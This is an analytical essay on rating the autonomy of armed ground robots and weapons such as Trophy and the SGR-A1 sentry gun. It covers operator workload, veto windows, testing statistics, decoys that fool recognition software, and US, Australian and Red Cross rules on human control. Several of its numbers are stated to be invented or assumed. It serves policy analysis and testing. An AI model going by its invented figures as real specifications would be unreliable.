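If one engagement in ten is a mistake, a level 4 supervisor would find seven or eight mistakes at the next contact, and a level 5 supervisor would find 75. These are averages for a fairly quiet sector. In a heavy attack, with one engagement per robot per minute, even the level 3 team would reach 100 in its 20 minutes.

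The sample permission for level 3 capped the robots at two engagements, but the entries for levels 4 and 5 require no such cap.

Small robots may not be able to fight for 30 hours anyway. Milani expects machines to change the robots' batteries, but he thinks people will still have to maintain the robots and reload their weapons. A soldier would then visit each robot well before tens of hours had passed. These visits provide supervision only if the soldier also checks what the robot has been shooting at.

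### What the data link can carry

Supervisors can only review what reaches them. Milani suggests mesh, relay and satellite links to get signals past hills and buildings, and he gives the section's command team the job of placing the relays. He gives no data rates, so the figures here are only assumptions:

- A live video stream needs 4 megabits per second.
- A still picture is 1.6 megabits.
- A short status message, with position, battery level and any detected objects, is 2 kilobits.
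- The section's whole radio network carries 5 megabits per second.

Live video from all 20 robots would need 80 megabits per second, 16 times what the network can carry. The four controllers could watch only one robot live between them. With still pictures, they could get a new picture from each robot about every six seconds. A status message from every robot each second would use less than 1% of the network's capacity.

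Most of the time, then, supervisors would see symbols on a map rather than camera pictures. To check what a symbol stands for, they would have to request a picture. A still would arrive in a third of a second if nothing else were using the network. A ten-second video clip, which might show whether people are climbing out with their hands up, would take eight seconds. A ten-second veto window would then leave two seconds to watch the clip and decide.

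One way round this is for the robot to send pictures only of proposed targets. The supervisor can then catch false alarms but not misses, since the robot sends nothing about a target it hasn't recognised. The supervisor also can't see what lies around the target, such as a farmhouse just outside the picture.

### Trials with many robots

The largest field trial of one person supervising many robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude without qualification that one person can. They measured the workload of their team's two trained commanders during the programme's final exercise, in November 2021 at a US Army urban training site. Each commander took shifts as the only person directing a swarm of small ground robots and drones.

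The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander could order a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, without specifying which robots to use. Software picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and the robots planned their own paths. The commander could also start parts of a mission plan prepared before the exercise. Oregon State University, where Adams works, quotes her comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments to it.

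An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and from a model of visual load. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, which would be about seven minutes of a three-and-a-half-hour run if the estimates were evenly spread. The commanders still completed their missions.

On the land scale, the swarm was at about level 3 for decisions, because a human chose the tactics. Yet 100 robots working in groups under one person look like "teams of teams", which is level 4. A high ratio of machines to people is therefore poor evidence of a high level in the other columns, because good software for giving orders to groups can also produce that ratio.

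The trial is less reassuring about weapons, because the "hostiles" and "non-combatants" were printed markers that the robots' cameras could read easily, and the robots disabled hostiles by Bluetooth. Nobody had to decide whether an unclear image showed a soldier or a civilian. The trial had only two commanders, both trained on the system, so it shows that the job is possible but not what share of soldiers could do it.

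Counting only the commander underestimates how many people a swarm needs. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, in which a commander made the decisions, a separate operator entered them into the system, and field staff switched the robots on and acted as safety spotters.

Simulations with ground robots usually give much smaller numbers, partly because people had to direct the robots one by one. Chen and colleagues describe two such experiments:

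- Participants inspected sites with two, four or eight robots. They completed more inspections with four than with two, but no more with eight. Going from two robots to four also more than doubled the time each robot spent waiting for its human.
- Participants searched for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots, setting waypoints and moving the cameras themselves. They found the most victims with 8, although their workload kept rising up to 12. The researchers put the limit for direct control somewhere between 8 and 12.

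The search experiment is close to level 2, and its result is well above Milani's figure of "fewer than five". But the robots were not under fire, and nobody had to approve a shot. Milani's figure seems reasonable for combat but is probably too cautious for an unarmed search.

In another experiment in the review, people supervised one, two or four ground robots. They had particular trouble when a robot worked correctly but did the wrong thing for the situation, such as following a poor route. At level 3 the human has to notice such errors, which gets harder with every robot added.

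The number of robots will also change during a fight as some break down and others arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload (2026)* examines how changes in swarm size affect the operator. A single figure in the oversight column can't show this effect.

### Attention and over-reliance

As machines need less help, the supervisor's job becomes watching for rare events, which people do badly. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which airline automation unexpectedly changed its mode 32 times and pilots noticed only one of the changes. In another experiment, people monitored video from a drone and a ground robot and had to report when a known target's symbol moved on their map. They missed most of the moves that happened just as the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. At the junction, a request for help from one robot could likewise cause the supervisor to miss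 that an enemy truck had moved.

A human who is paying attention may still trust the machine too much. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment on simulated battlefield decisions. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to fight it. Some saw a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others saw the software's recommendations as a ranked list, the top three choices or a single best choice. The software's advice was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

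Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Wrong recommendations made accuracy fall sharply, and the drop was larger with the software that was right 80% of the time, presumably because people had less reason to doubt it. Participants who saw only the facts had no such drop, since they still had to work out the answer themselves.

In level 2 targeting, a better machine makes the human less likely to catch its mistakes. It also makes fewer mistakes, so the total number that go uncaught may still fall. A tester can find out whether it does only by including wrong proposals in the trial and counting how many the operator approves.

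Chen and colleagues report, however, that operators become less willing to act on alerts when many of them are false. An operator at the junction, where two thirds of the requests to fire were mistaken, might start refusing them all, including the one that would have protected the farm. Under time pressure, she might instead approve them without checking them. It is hard to predict which she would do.

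Giving the operator a veto is no safer. In a simulation with four aircraft, also described by Chen and colleagues, one version of the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator stopped it. Operators using it destroyed more targets by mistake than those using less automated versions.

Parasuraman and colleagues recommend automating the collection and analysis of information as far as necessary, but leaving people a real part in the decision unless the software is completely reliable. For a level 2 robot, this could mean showing the operator a picture, a range and a direction of movement, and letting her classify the object before she sees the software's answer. The review by Chen and colleagues gives some support for this order. People who saw the software's answer along with the scene tended to over-rely on it, while those who decided first tended to keep to their own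 judgment, even when the software was better. An operator who classifies first would therefore also reject some correct answers from the software.

Independent checks also take longer. If each request took the infantry section's controllers a minute instead of 30 seconds, a controller with five robots would be busy 98% of the time. To stay under 70%, each controller could supervise only three robots, and the section would have 12 robots instead of 20.

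## Rating whole systems: worked examples

Rating one machine column by column usually produces several different levels. Milani expected a single system to mix levels, whereas J3016 assigns each driving feature exactly one.

J3016 can do this partly because, as SAE International points out, a driver uses a car's features one after another. An armed vehicle's functions run at the same time, so a rating has to cover all of them. For example, a tank's driver may be steering while the gunner aims at a bunker and a separate system scans for incoming rockets.

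### The procedure

1. Name the mode in use. If a weapon can fire both with and without approval, each mode needs its own rating.
2. State the conditions, including the kind of target. J3016 has a term for a level combined with its operating conditions, a "usage specification", and every driving feature has one.
3. Rate each column. Behaviours and decisions share one number, each weapon gets its own targeting row, and the vehicle and the weapon get separate recovery entries if they differ. A machine reaches a level only if it does everything in that level's entry. (J3016 likewise treats what it lists for a level as the minimum.) If the facts aren't public, write "unknown".
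4. Record the level profile, with the evidence for each rating and the kind of source it came from.
5. Ask whether one number would be honest.

Raters assign the single number last because a rater who starts with "this is a level 3 robot" will tend to score every unclear fact as a 3.

The kind of source matters because a maker knows which modes a weapon has, but the user decides which one is on. Makers also want to sell their weapons, and armies at war want to look successful, so an independent observer is a better source than either.

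### A tank with a modern fire control system

Milani gives tank fire control systems as an example of level 1. A typical modern system measures the range with a laser, works out how high to point the gun and how far ahead of a moving target, and holds that aim while the tank drives over bumps. The gunner still finds the target and fires. The rating is for a typical tank, not a particular model.

| Column | Rating | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
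|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours and decisions | 0 | A driver steers and the commander chooses where to go | Typical design |
| Targeting, main gun | 1 | The crew choose the target and fire; the system aims | Milani's example, typical design |
| Failure recovery | 0 | The crew deal with faults | Typical design |
| Scenario | Not applicable for driving, "some" for the gun | The laser needs a clear view of the target | Typical design |
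| Supervisory oversight | 0 | Each person has one crew position | Typical design |
| Interaction frequency | 0 or 1 | Constant | Typical design |

The 1 for targeting requires a loose reading of the scale, because the targeting column has the same entry, "Human", at levels 0 and 1 and so can't show the effect of a fire control system. The machine's only new job at level 1 is in the behaviours column, where it runs "controls", which Milani presumably meant to include controls for the gun. But recording the fire control system there would give a tank a 1 for movement even if its driver does all the steering, so it is clearer to put the 1 in the gun's own row.

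J3016 puts ordinary cruise control at level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to outside events such as traffic. By analogy, a stabiliser that only keeps the barrel steady would leave a gun at level 0, while a system that adjusts the gun's aim as the target moves would raise it to level 1. To reach level 2, the system would have to find targets itself and fire once the gunner approved.

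"A level 1 tank" is therefore a misleading description, because the tank has one level 1 function and a crew who do everything else.

### An active protection system

An active protection system defends an armoured vehicle against anti-tank rockets and missiles. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 17 models that shoot at the incoming projectile. One is Trophy, which Israel used on its Merkava tanks in the 2014 Gaza conflict.

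A radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensor detects the projectile. Software uses the projectile's speed and path to determine whether it is a threat, and the system fires a rocket or a shotgun-like blast at it. According to SIPRI, all 17 models do this without human approval because there is no time for it. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. The crew can override the system or switch it off, but nobody could check a target and veto the shot in 300 milliseconds.

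| Column | Rating | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours and decisions | 0 | The crew drive and choose where to go | Typical design |
| Targeting, protection system | 3 | It selects and engages projectiles by speed and path, without approval | Independent survey |
| Failure recovery, vehicle | 0 | The crew deal with faults | Typical design |
| Failure recovery, weapon | Below 4 | The crew can override it or shut it down if something goes wrong | Independent survey |
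| Scenario | Some | It engages only incoming projectiles | Independent survey |
| Supervisory oversight | 0 | Each person has one crew position | Typical design |
| Interaction frequency | 0 or 1 for driving, unknown for the weapon | Driving needs constant attention; the weapon needs no contact for each shot | Typical design, independent survey |

The vehicle has almost no driving automation, but it carries a weapon that fires without approval. A Merkava carries both the Trophy protection system and a fire control system, so it needs two targeting rows, with the main gun rated 1 and Trophy rated 3.

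Moving Trophy to an uncrewed vehicle would create an autonomous weapon system in Milani's sense without changing the targeting level. The recovery entry might change, because published details suggest that Trophy on an uncrewed vehicle shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. However, SIPRI found less public information about that arrangement.

The conditions matter a great deal for this kind of weapon. Many models use explosive rounds, which could injure soldiers walking beside the vehicle. SIPRI lists this risk to civilians and friendly forces among the American military's concerns, though Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014. Models also differ in the directions they cover. The Soviet Drozd protected only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so its crew had to turn the turret to protect another side. A useful rating would therefore include the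 protected arc and the distance that people on foot should keep from the vehicle.

### Why a brief action should still count

J3016 would exclude Trophy because, like automatic emergency braking, it acts only for a moment. This exclusion is in both the 2018 edition, which Milani's table cites, and the September 2026 edition. Milani doesn't mention it, so a rater could easily assume that it carries over. The Merkava's profile would then show a human driver, a human gunner and no weapon that fires by itself.

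The exclusion makes sense for cars, because a driver whose car has emergency braking must watch the road exactly as before. Trophy is similar in that it doesn't take over anyone's work, since no crew member ever had the job of shooting down rockets. But the targeting column is about whether a human approves each use of a weapon. The answer doesn't depend on how long the action lasts, and most shots last only a moment whoever fires them.

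Trophy monitors continuously for projectiles, but that isn't enough to keep it on the scale. J3016 calls an operation "sustained" rather than momentary if it continues between events as well as during them, yet it excludes emergency braking systems, which also monitor the road continuously.

J3016 also excludes features that only warn the driver. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly detects people and alerts an operator, so a rater who copied both exclusions could leave the gun's detection function unrated, as well as Trophy.

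A better rule for the land scale is to rate every function that can fire a kinetic weapon or find targets for one, however briefly it acts. This rule would exclude jammers that confuse a missile's guidance, as Milani's definition does.

The drawback is that a system that only shoots down rockets gets the same targeting level, 3, as a robot that hunts people within preset parameters. US policy partly separates the two. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the national security website The Cipher Brief, describes a US category of "operator-supervised" weapons, which may select and engage targets in time-critical defence of a base or vehicle. The land scale has no such category, so a rater should write "incoming projectiles only" next to the 3.

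### A sentry gun with a disputed mode

In 2006, Samsung finished developing the SGR-A1, a gun turret that detects people. South Korea wanted it for the border with North Korea, but the armistice bans such weapons from the Demilitarized Zone. According to SIPRI, the army never fielded it there but tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it was out of service by 2017.

Sources disagree about how the gun fires. SIPRI reports that it can only alert an operator, who takes control, warns the detected person through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot. Other sources say the gun has a mode in which it fires by itself. The ratings here are for the alert mode.

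| Column | Rating | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours and decisions | 2 | It watches a sector that people chose | Independent survey, inference |
| Targeting | 1 | It detects people; an operator takes control and decides whether to fire | Independent survey of published reports |
| Failure recovery | Unknown | None published | None |
| Scenario | Some | It works from a fixed post and detects people by heat and movement | Independent survey |
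| Supervisory oversight | 0 | It needs at least one operator and one commander | Independent survey of published reports |
| Interaction frequency | Unknown | An operator takes over at each alert, but the number of alerts isn't public | Inference |

The SGR-A1's job resembles a screen, which is a level 3 task, but the gun gets only a 2 because the people who installed it chose where it stands, which way it faces and what it reports. DODAAM, another South Korean company, sells a version of its Super aEgis II sentry gun mounted on an uncrewed ground vehicle. Those choices have to be made again every time the vehicle moves, so the same scanning could be part of a level 2 technique or a level 3 task, depending on whether a person or the system makes them.

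The 1 for targeting is also a strict reading. The machine does the detecting, as at level 2, but level 2 also requires it to fire after approval, and here the operator takes over the gun. If the operator only pressed "approve" and the gun did the rest, the rating would be 2. In the disputed mode it would be 3. (A fixed gun isn't a vehicle, so Milani's definition of an autonomous weapon system would strictly exclude it even then.)

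A rater who doesn't know whether the disputed mode exists should rate the alert mode and list the other as unconfirmed. Writing "1 to 3" would suggest that the gun's level varies within one mode, when the uncertainty is about which modes it has.

The Super aEgis II is better documented. DODAAM first designed it to detect, warn and fire by itself, but prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then manually command it to fire. In the second, the gun fires by itself while someone supervises and can override it. In the third, it fires without supervision. The first mode is level 2 at most, and the other two are level 3 if the gun follows preset parameters.

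DODAAM says that all its customers use the password mode. This is much weaker evidence than its description of the modes themselves, because it concerns how other people use the product, and a buyer could presumably change the setting later.

SIPRI notes that the guns can't tell civilians from soldiers, though the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender and the Super aEgis II can reportedly detect explosives under clothing. These abilities give the operator more information in the alert mode, but in an unsupervised mode the gun could kill someone trying to surrender if the software missed a raised arm.

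### Ukrainian robots that held positions for 45 days

The Cipher Brief reported that in late 2025 armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in a row. People controlled them from safe locations, and the robots were reloaded every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called this a first in modern warfare. The article doesn't name the robots or their weapons, and it offers no independent confirmation.

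| Column | Rating | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours and decisions | 0 | Remote control; 1 if the robots could hold their own speed or heading | Opinion article |
| Targeting | 0 | Remote control; no report of aiming aids or automatic detection | Opinion article, inference |
| Failure recovery | Unknown | None published | None |
| Scenario | Unknown | Front-line positions in late 2025, without details of weather, ground or jamming | Opinion article |
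| Supervisory oversight | Unknown | The number of operators isn't public | None |
| Interaction frequency | 0 or 1 | An operator has to act whenever a robot moves or fires | Inference |

The numbers in this story make the robots sound far more automated than they were. Although 48 hours fits Milani's interaction frequency for level 5, which is tens of hours, a reload isn't an interaction in his sense, because the interval between reloads depends on how much ammunition a robot carries and how often it fires. A rifle fixed to a post, with no automation, would also need reloading, perhaps every 48 hours.

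The 45 days are evidence of endurance and good logistics. They involved about 22 reloads, and someone had to control the robots in between. If one person at a time watched one robot round the clock, that would take 1,080 hours, or 135 eight-hour shifts. The robots replaced soldiers at the position but still needed people on duty elsewhere. That may still be well worth it for an army short of infantry, since those people were in safe places.

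The Cipher Brief also doesn't specify whether the same robots stayed in place throughout. If each drove back to reload while another took over, "45 days" describes a rotation of machines. A rater would need to know the longest time any single robot worked, and how many broke down, before crediting the robots with reliability.

### A self-driving vehicle with a mine-clearing charge

The ratings for the heavy RACER vehicle in the October 2025 minefield demonstration show the opposite pattern to those for the tank with Trophy. It is unclear who ordered the launch of the explosive line, so the targeting rating assumes that a soldier ordered it by remote control.

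| Column | Rating | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours and decisions | 2 | RACER vehicles drove off road without intervention; it is unclear who chose the waypoints | Developer's claim |
| Targeting | 0 | A soldier chose the lane and launched the line | Assumption |
| Failure recovery | Unknown | None published | None |
| Scenario | Some | Off-road ground and a minefield demonstration | Developer's claim |
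| Supervisory oversight | Unknown | None published | None |
| Interaction frequency | Unknown | DARPA gives no intervention rates | None |

DARPA funded and ran RACER, so its account counts as a developer's claim, even though soldiers took part. It seems reasonable to count a mine-clearing charge as a kinetic weapon in Milani's sense, though this is open to question, because anyone standing in the lane would be in great danger.

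The vehicle's driving is impressive, but it doesn't show who fires the charge. A headline about an "autonomous breaching vehicle" could describe one whose charge soldiers launch by radio or one that decides for itself when to launch, and both would have the same movement rating. If soldiers do launch this vehicle's charge by radio, nobody could fire it after losing the link, though the vehicle might keep driving.

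Half the table's columns are marked "unknown". Filling them with 2s to match the driving rating would make one developer's claim about navigation look like evidence about recovery and supervision. A buyer should ask the maker about each unknown.

### Reducing a profile to one number

Three simple ways to rate a whole system are to take its lowest rating, its highest rating or its targeting rating alone. The examples here use only the ratings for movement and targeting, because too many of the others are unknown. The tank appears twice, once for each weapon.

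| System and mode | Movement and decisions | Targeting | Lowest | Highest | Targeting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, main gun | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tank, protection system on | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| SGR-A1, alert mode | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ukrainian robots, remote control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RACER heavy vehicle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the systems are ranked by their lowest rating, the SGR-A1 ranks first, mainly because a fixed gun needs no driver, and the other four tie for last. This method suits questions about staffing, since a 0 means that some job still needs a human all the time. It is also a good check on a seller who calls a whole vehicle autonomous, but it gives the tank with Trophy the same rating as a robot that a human steers and fires.

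If each system is rated by its highest-rated function, the protection system comes first, the SGR-A1 and the RACER vehicle tie for second, and the Ukrainian robots come last. This method suits an office that must choose which of many systems to examine closely, because one highly automated function is enough to raise the number. However, the number doesn't show which function that is. The RACER vehicle gets its 2 for driving, but a reader could easily think it proposes targets for a human to approve. Sellers will also like this method because it gives every product the highest possible number.

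When the systems are ranked by targeting alone, the protection system is still first, but the RACER vehicle drops from joint second to joint last and the tank's main gun overtakes it. This method suits questions about who approves each shot. It leaves out movement, so it would be a poor guide to how many drivers an army needs. If a vehicle has several weapons, its number should come from the weapon with the highest targeting level. Otherwise a Merkava could get a 1 for its main gun even while Trophy was switched on.

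Taking an average would be worse than any of these. The RACER vehicle would average 1, which on the land scale would wrongly mean that a human guides it round every rock. The tank with Trophy would average 1.5, which isn't a level. SAE International treats its level numbers as labels rather than quantities. Milani's levels run in order within each column, but nothing suggests that going from 0 to 1 in driving is as big a step as going from 2 to 3 in targeting.

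The facts about a system can affect its ranking more than the choice of method does. If the SGR-A1 really had a mode in which it fired by itself, its profile in that mode would be 2 for movement and 3 for targeting. It would then rank first or joint first by all three methods.

Of the five profiles, only the Ukrainian robots' has the same rating for movement and targeting, so "level 0" would be a fair summary of how people used them, if the report is accurate. For the others, giving both ratings, as in "movement 0, targeting 3", takes only a few more words than "level 3" and is much harder to misread. Where a form has room for only one number, targeting is the best choice for an armed system, because targeting levels 2 and 3 differ in whether a human approves each shot. The entry should then read "targeting 3, automatic mode", so that nobody takes it for a rating of the whole vehicle.

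## Using a level in requirements, tests and legal review

A buyer cannot tell from an entry such as "targeting 3, automatic mode" how often the gun would fire at the wrong truck. On both scales, a level depends on who is meant to do a job, not how well they do it. Two guns could therefore both be correctly rated level 3 even if one shot at farmers a hundred times as often as the other.

Levels are still useful in contracts and law. SAE International intends J3016 to help lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers and to give engineers a framework for specifications. With the land scale, a buyer can similarly exclude every weapon above targeting level 2, and a lawyer can tell from the level whether anyone approves each shot. But if a contract specifies only "a level 3 weapon", the buyer would have to accept almost any gun that fires by preset rules.

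### Turning a cell into a requirement

Milani's table describes targeting at level 3 only as "System engagement conditional on predefined parameters". A tester can't pass or fail a weapon on that description because it doesn't specify the parameters, an acceptable error rate or a human's role. In his main text, Milani recommends using several performance measures and defining them upfront, because the software's inner workings are hard to interpret.

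For the two robots that screen the track junction, the cell could become the requirement below. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Daylight or dusk, visibility over 300 metres, no snow, no civilians within 300 metres while the gun is live | Log the conditions for every trial |
| Permitted targets | Light trucks with a mounted machine gun, within 300 metres of the junction, 14:00 to 18:00, two engagements for the pair | Present targets just outside each limit |
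| Wrong engagements | The robot fires at fewer than 1% of the other objects that approach, shown with 95% confidence | 300 approaches without a wrong shot |
| Missed targets | The robot engages at least 80% of permitted targets | Separate trials with gun trucks |
| Human action beforehand | The commander sets the limits and confirms that the area is clear | Check that soldiers can do this with the information they would really have |
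| Human action during use | The operator can stop any shot within 10 seconds of a warning | Stage wrong targets without telling the operator when |
| Lost link | The gun holds fire within 2 seconds; after a gap of over 30 seconds, a human has to rearm it | Jam the link at random moments |

The requirement needs a limit on missed targets because a robot that never fires would otherwise pass. Although the conditions exclude civilians, the trials should also include tractors and family cars because the commander's check of the area may miss someone.

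Even large programmes don't always write their requirements this carefully. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Four of the officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The ten are a small part of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

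### What 300 clean trials show

In the test for wrong engagements, a trial is one approach by one object that isn't a permitted target. The gun fires blanks, and any shot is a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99^300, or 4.9%.

A weapon that fails 1% of the time has less than a one in twenty chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a worse weapon has even less. If a weapon does complete 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For any number of trials without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

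| Failures | Trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A good weapon can easily fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the allowed rate, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. Its maker will naturally ask for another attempt. But if the buyer allows three attempts and counts the best, a weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 14% chance of passing. It is fairer to plan a longer test from the start. With 473 trials, the weapon can fail once and still meet the 1% limit.

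A 1% failure rate may also be far too high. If valid targets are as rare as in the earlier quiet-afternoon example, about half of the robots' identifications would be wrong at that rate. Getting 90% of them right would require a failure rate of 0.1%. Showing that would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 150 days of testing at 20 trials a day.

Independence is the assumption that testers are most likely to break. Suppose they drive ten vehicles past the robot 30 times each. If the software's mistakes depend mainly on the vehicle, so that it gets a given vehicle right every time or wrong every time, the test amounts to ten trials rather than 300, and the upper limit is 26%.

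The result also covers only the conditions tested. If 100 of the trials take place in daylight, 100 at dusk and 100 in smoke, the limit for each condition alone is 3%, and the trials give no evidence about snow.

### Enemies and software updates

An enemy can make the test out of date by using decoys. If one object in ten is a decoy that fools the software half the time, a failure rate of 1% rises to about 6%. The cap on engagements reduces the harm, but two plywood gun trucks could use up the pair's whole allowance and leave the junction undefended. Better camouflage would mostly raise the number of missed targets instead.

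More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because an enemy looks for the software's worst case and the test measured its average. A separate team should try to fool the robot and report its results separately from the 300 trials. Milani mentions two remedies for images designed to fool software: filtering the camera's pictures and training the software on such attacks. Both change the software, so the tested version is no longer the one in use.

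Strictly, no trials have tested the new version. Engineers can replay recordings from the earlier trials to check that it still recognises the same objects. This is quick and catches many mistakes, but it can't show how the robot would have moved or what it would then have seen. If an update changes only the radio software, repeating the link trials may be enough. If it retrains target recognition, the testers should repeat all 300 trials. This takes 15 days at 20 trials a day, so a team that retrains target recognition every week would never finish testing a version before replacing it.

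Under a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule is reasonable if retraining a weapon's recognition software counts as a material change. If it doesn't, a service could keep relying on a safety review of software that the weapon no longer runs.

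The land scale doesn't help to spot such changes, because a level 3 weapon stays at level 3 after retraining. Monitoring weapons in service would help, but three of the ten officials the GAO surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, whose operator selects the targets, from autonomous weapons, which select their own. It calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

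The directive's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons closely matches the land scale's line between levels 2 and 3 for targeting. Above that line, the directive takes account of whether someone can stop the weapon, which the land scale leaves out. The directive has no equivalent of the land scale's distinctions between levels 3, 4 and 5.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes from the Congressional Research Service. It doesn't require a human to approve every shot. US officials have long treated "appropriate" as flexible, so the judgment may consist of choosing the place, time and target types in advance. A level 3 weapon can meet that standard. The phrase suits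 a policy that covers everything from missiles to sentry guns, but a tester can't measure "appropriate", so each project still needs something like the table of requirements above.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

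These rules may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon hadn't published a new version by the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian news report based on the *Washington Post*. Congress is also working on rules, and a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anyone relying on the 2023 text should first check whether it is still in force.

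NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that looks ahead to AI starting actions while humans monitor. Humans now start those actions. For a weapon, the change would probably mean moving from level 2 to level 3. But the passage comes from a chapter on the future, and a Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

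### Legal review under Article 36

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Australia is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

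The treaty doesn't set out how to carry out a review, and states don't have to publish the results. Reviewers usually ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For a level 3 robot, the last question covers the software as well as the bullet, so reviewers need the software's error rates, the conditions of the trials and the results of attempts to fool it.

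Existing law also governs each attack. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that armed forces have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. At level 2 the operator can consider these duties before each shot, but at level 3 the commander has to consider them when she sets the parameters, for every attack the robots might make in the next four hours. She can't know at 14:00 whether a school bus will be beside the gun truck at 16:30. The law doesn't rule out decisions made in advance, but they are harder to justify over longer periods and in busier places.

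The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer. Reviewers could approve the robots for gun trucks in an evacuated area but not for a village. A commander would find such conditions more useful than a level.

Short deadlines could also become a problem. Hegseth's memo sets a target of 10 days for the legal review of a counter-drone weapon, counted from when the reviewers have the information they need. That may be enough time to read a good test report, but not to order new trials if the report is weak.

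### Australia's position

Australia has no specific ban on autonomous weapons. It described its Article 36 reviews in a 2018 paper to the UN talks and its "system of control" in a 2019 paper. Australia argued that control comes from many stages together, including design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures, not only from a person approving the final shot.

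Under that approach, Australia could lawfully field a level 3 weapon if the other controls were strong enough. This is sensible in principle, because approval by a badly informed operator is a weak safeguard. But each stage may rely on the others to catch problems. A legal reviewer may assume the rules of engagement will keep civilians away, while whoever writes those rules assumes the reviewer has checked the software. A level profile with named evidence for each rating would make such gaps easier to find.

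In 2023 Australia joined the United States and several other countries in proposing draft articles that derived limits on autonomous weapons from existing humanitarian law. Australia uses these papers to show other governments its approach. They aren't procurement rules, so a buyer should check for newer Defence instructions.

### The Red Cross's limits

Milani summarizes a study of autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which called for three kinds of human control. Each corresponds roughly to part of the land scale:

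- Controls on the weapon limit where and how long it operates and include ways to make it fail safely or switch it off. They belong with the targeting and failure recovery columns.
- Controls on the environment restrict the weapon to places where it can tell combatants from civilians well enough. They belong with the scenario column.
- Controls through human-machine interaction let people supervise the weapon, override it or abort its task. They belong with the two supervision columns.

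A level doesn't show whether any of these controls is adequate, because a level 3 weapon may operate for ten seconds or ten days, in an empty desert or a town.

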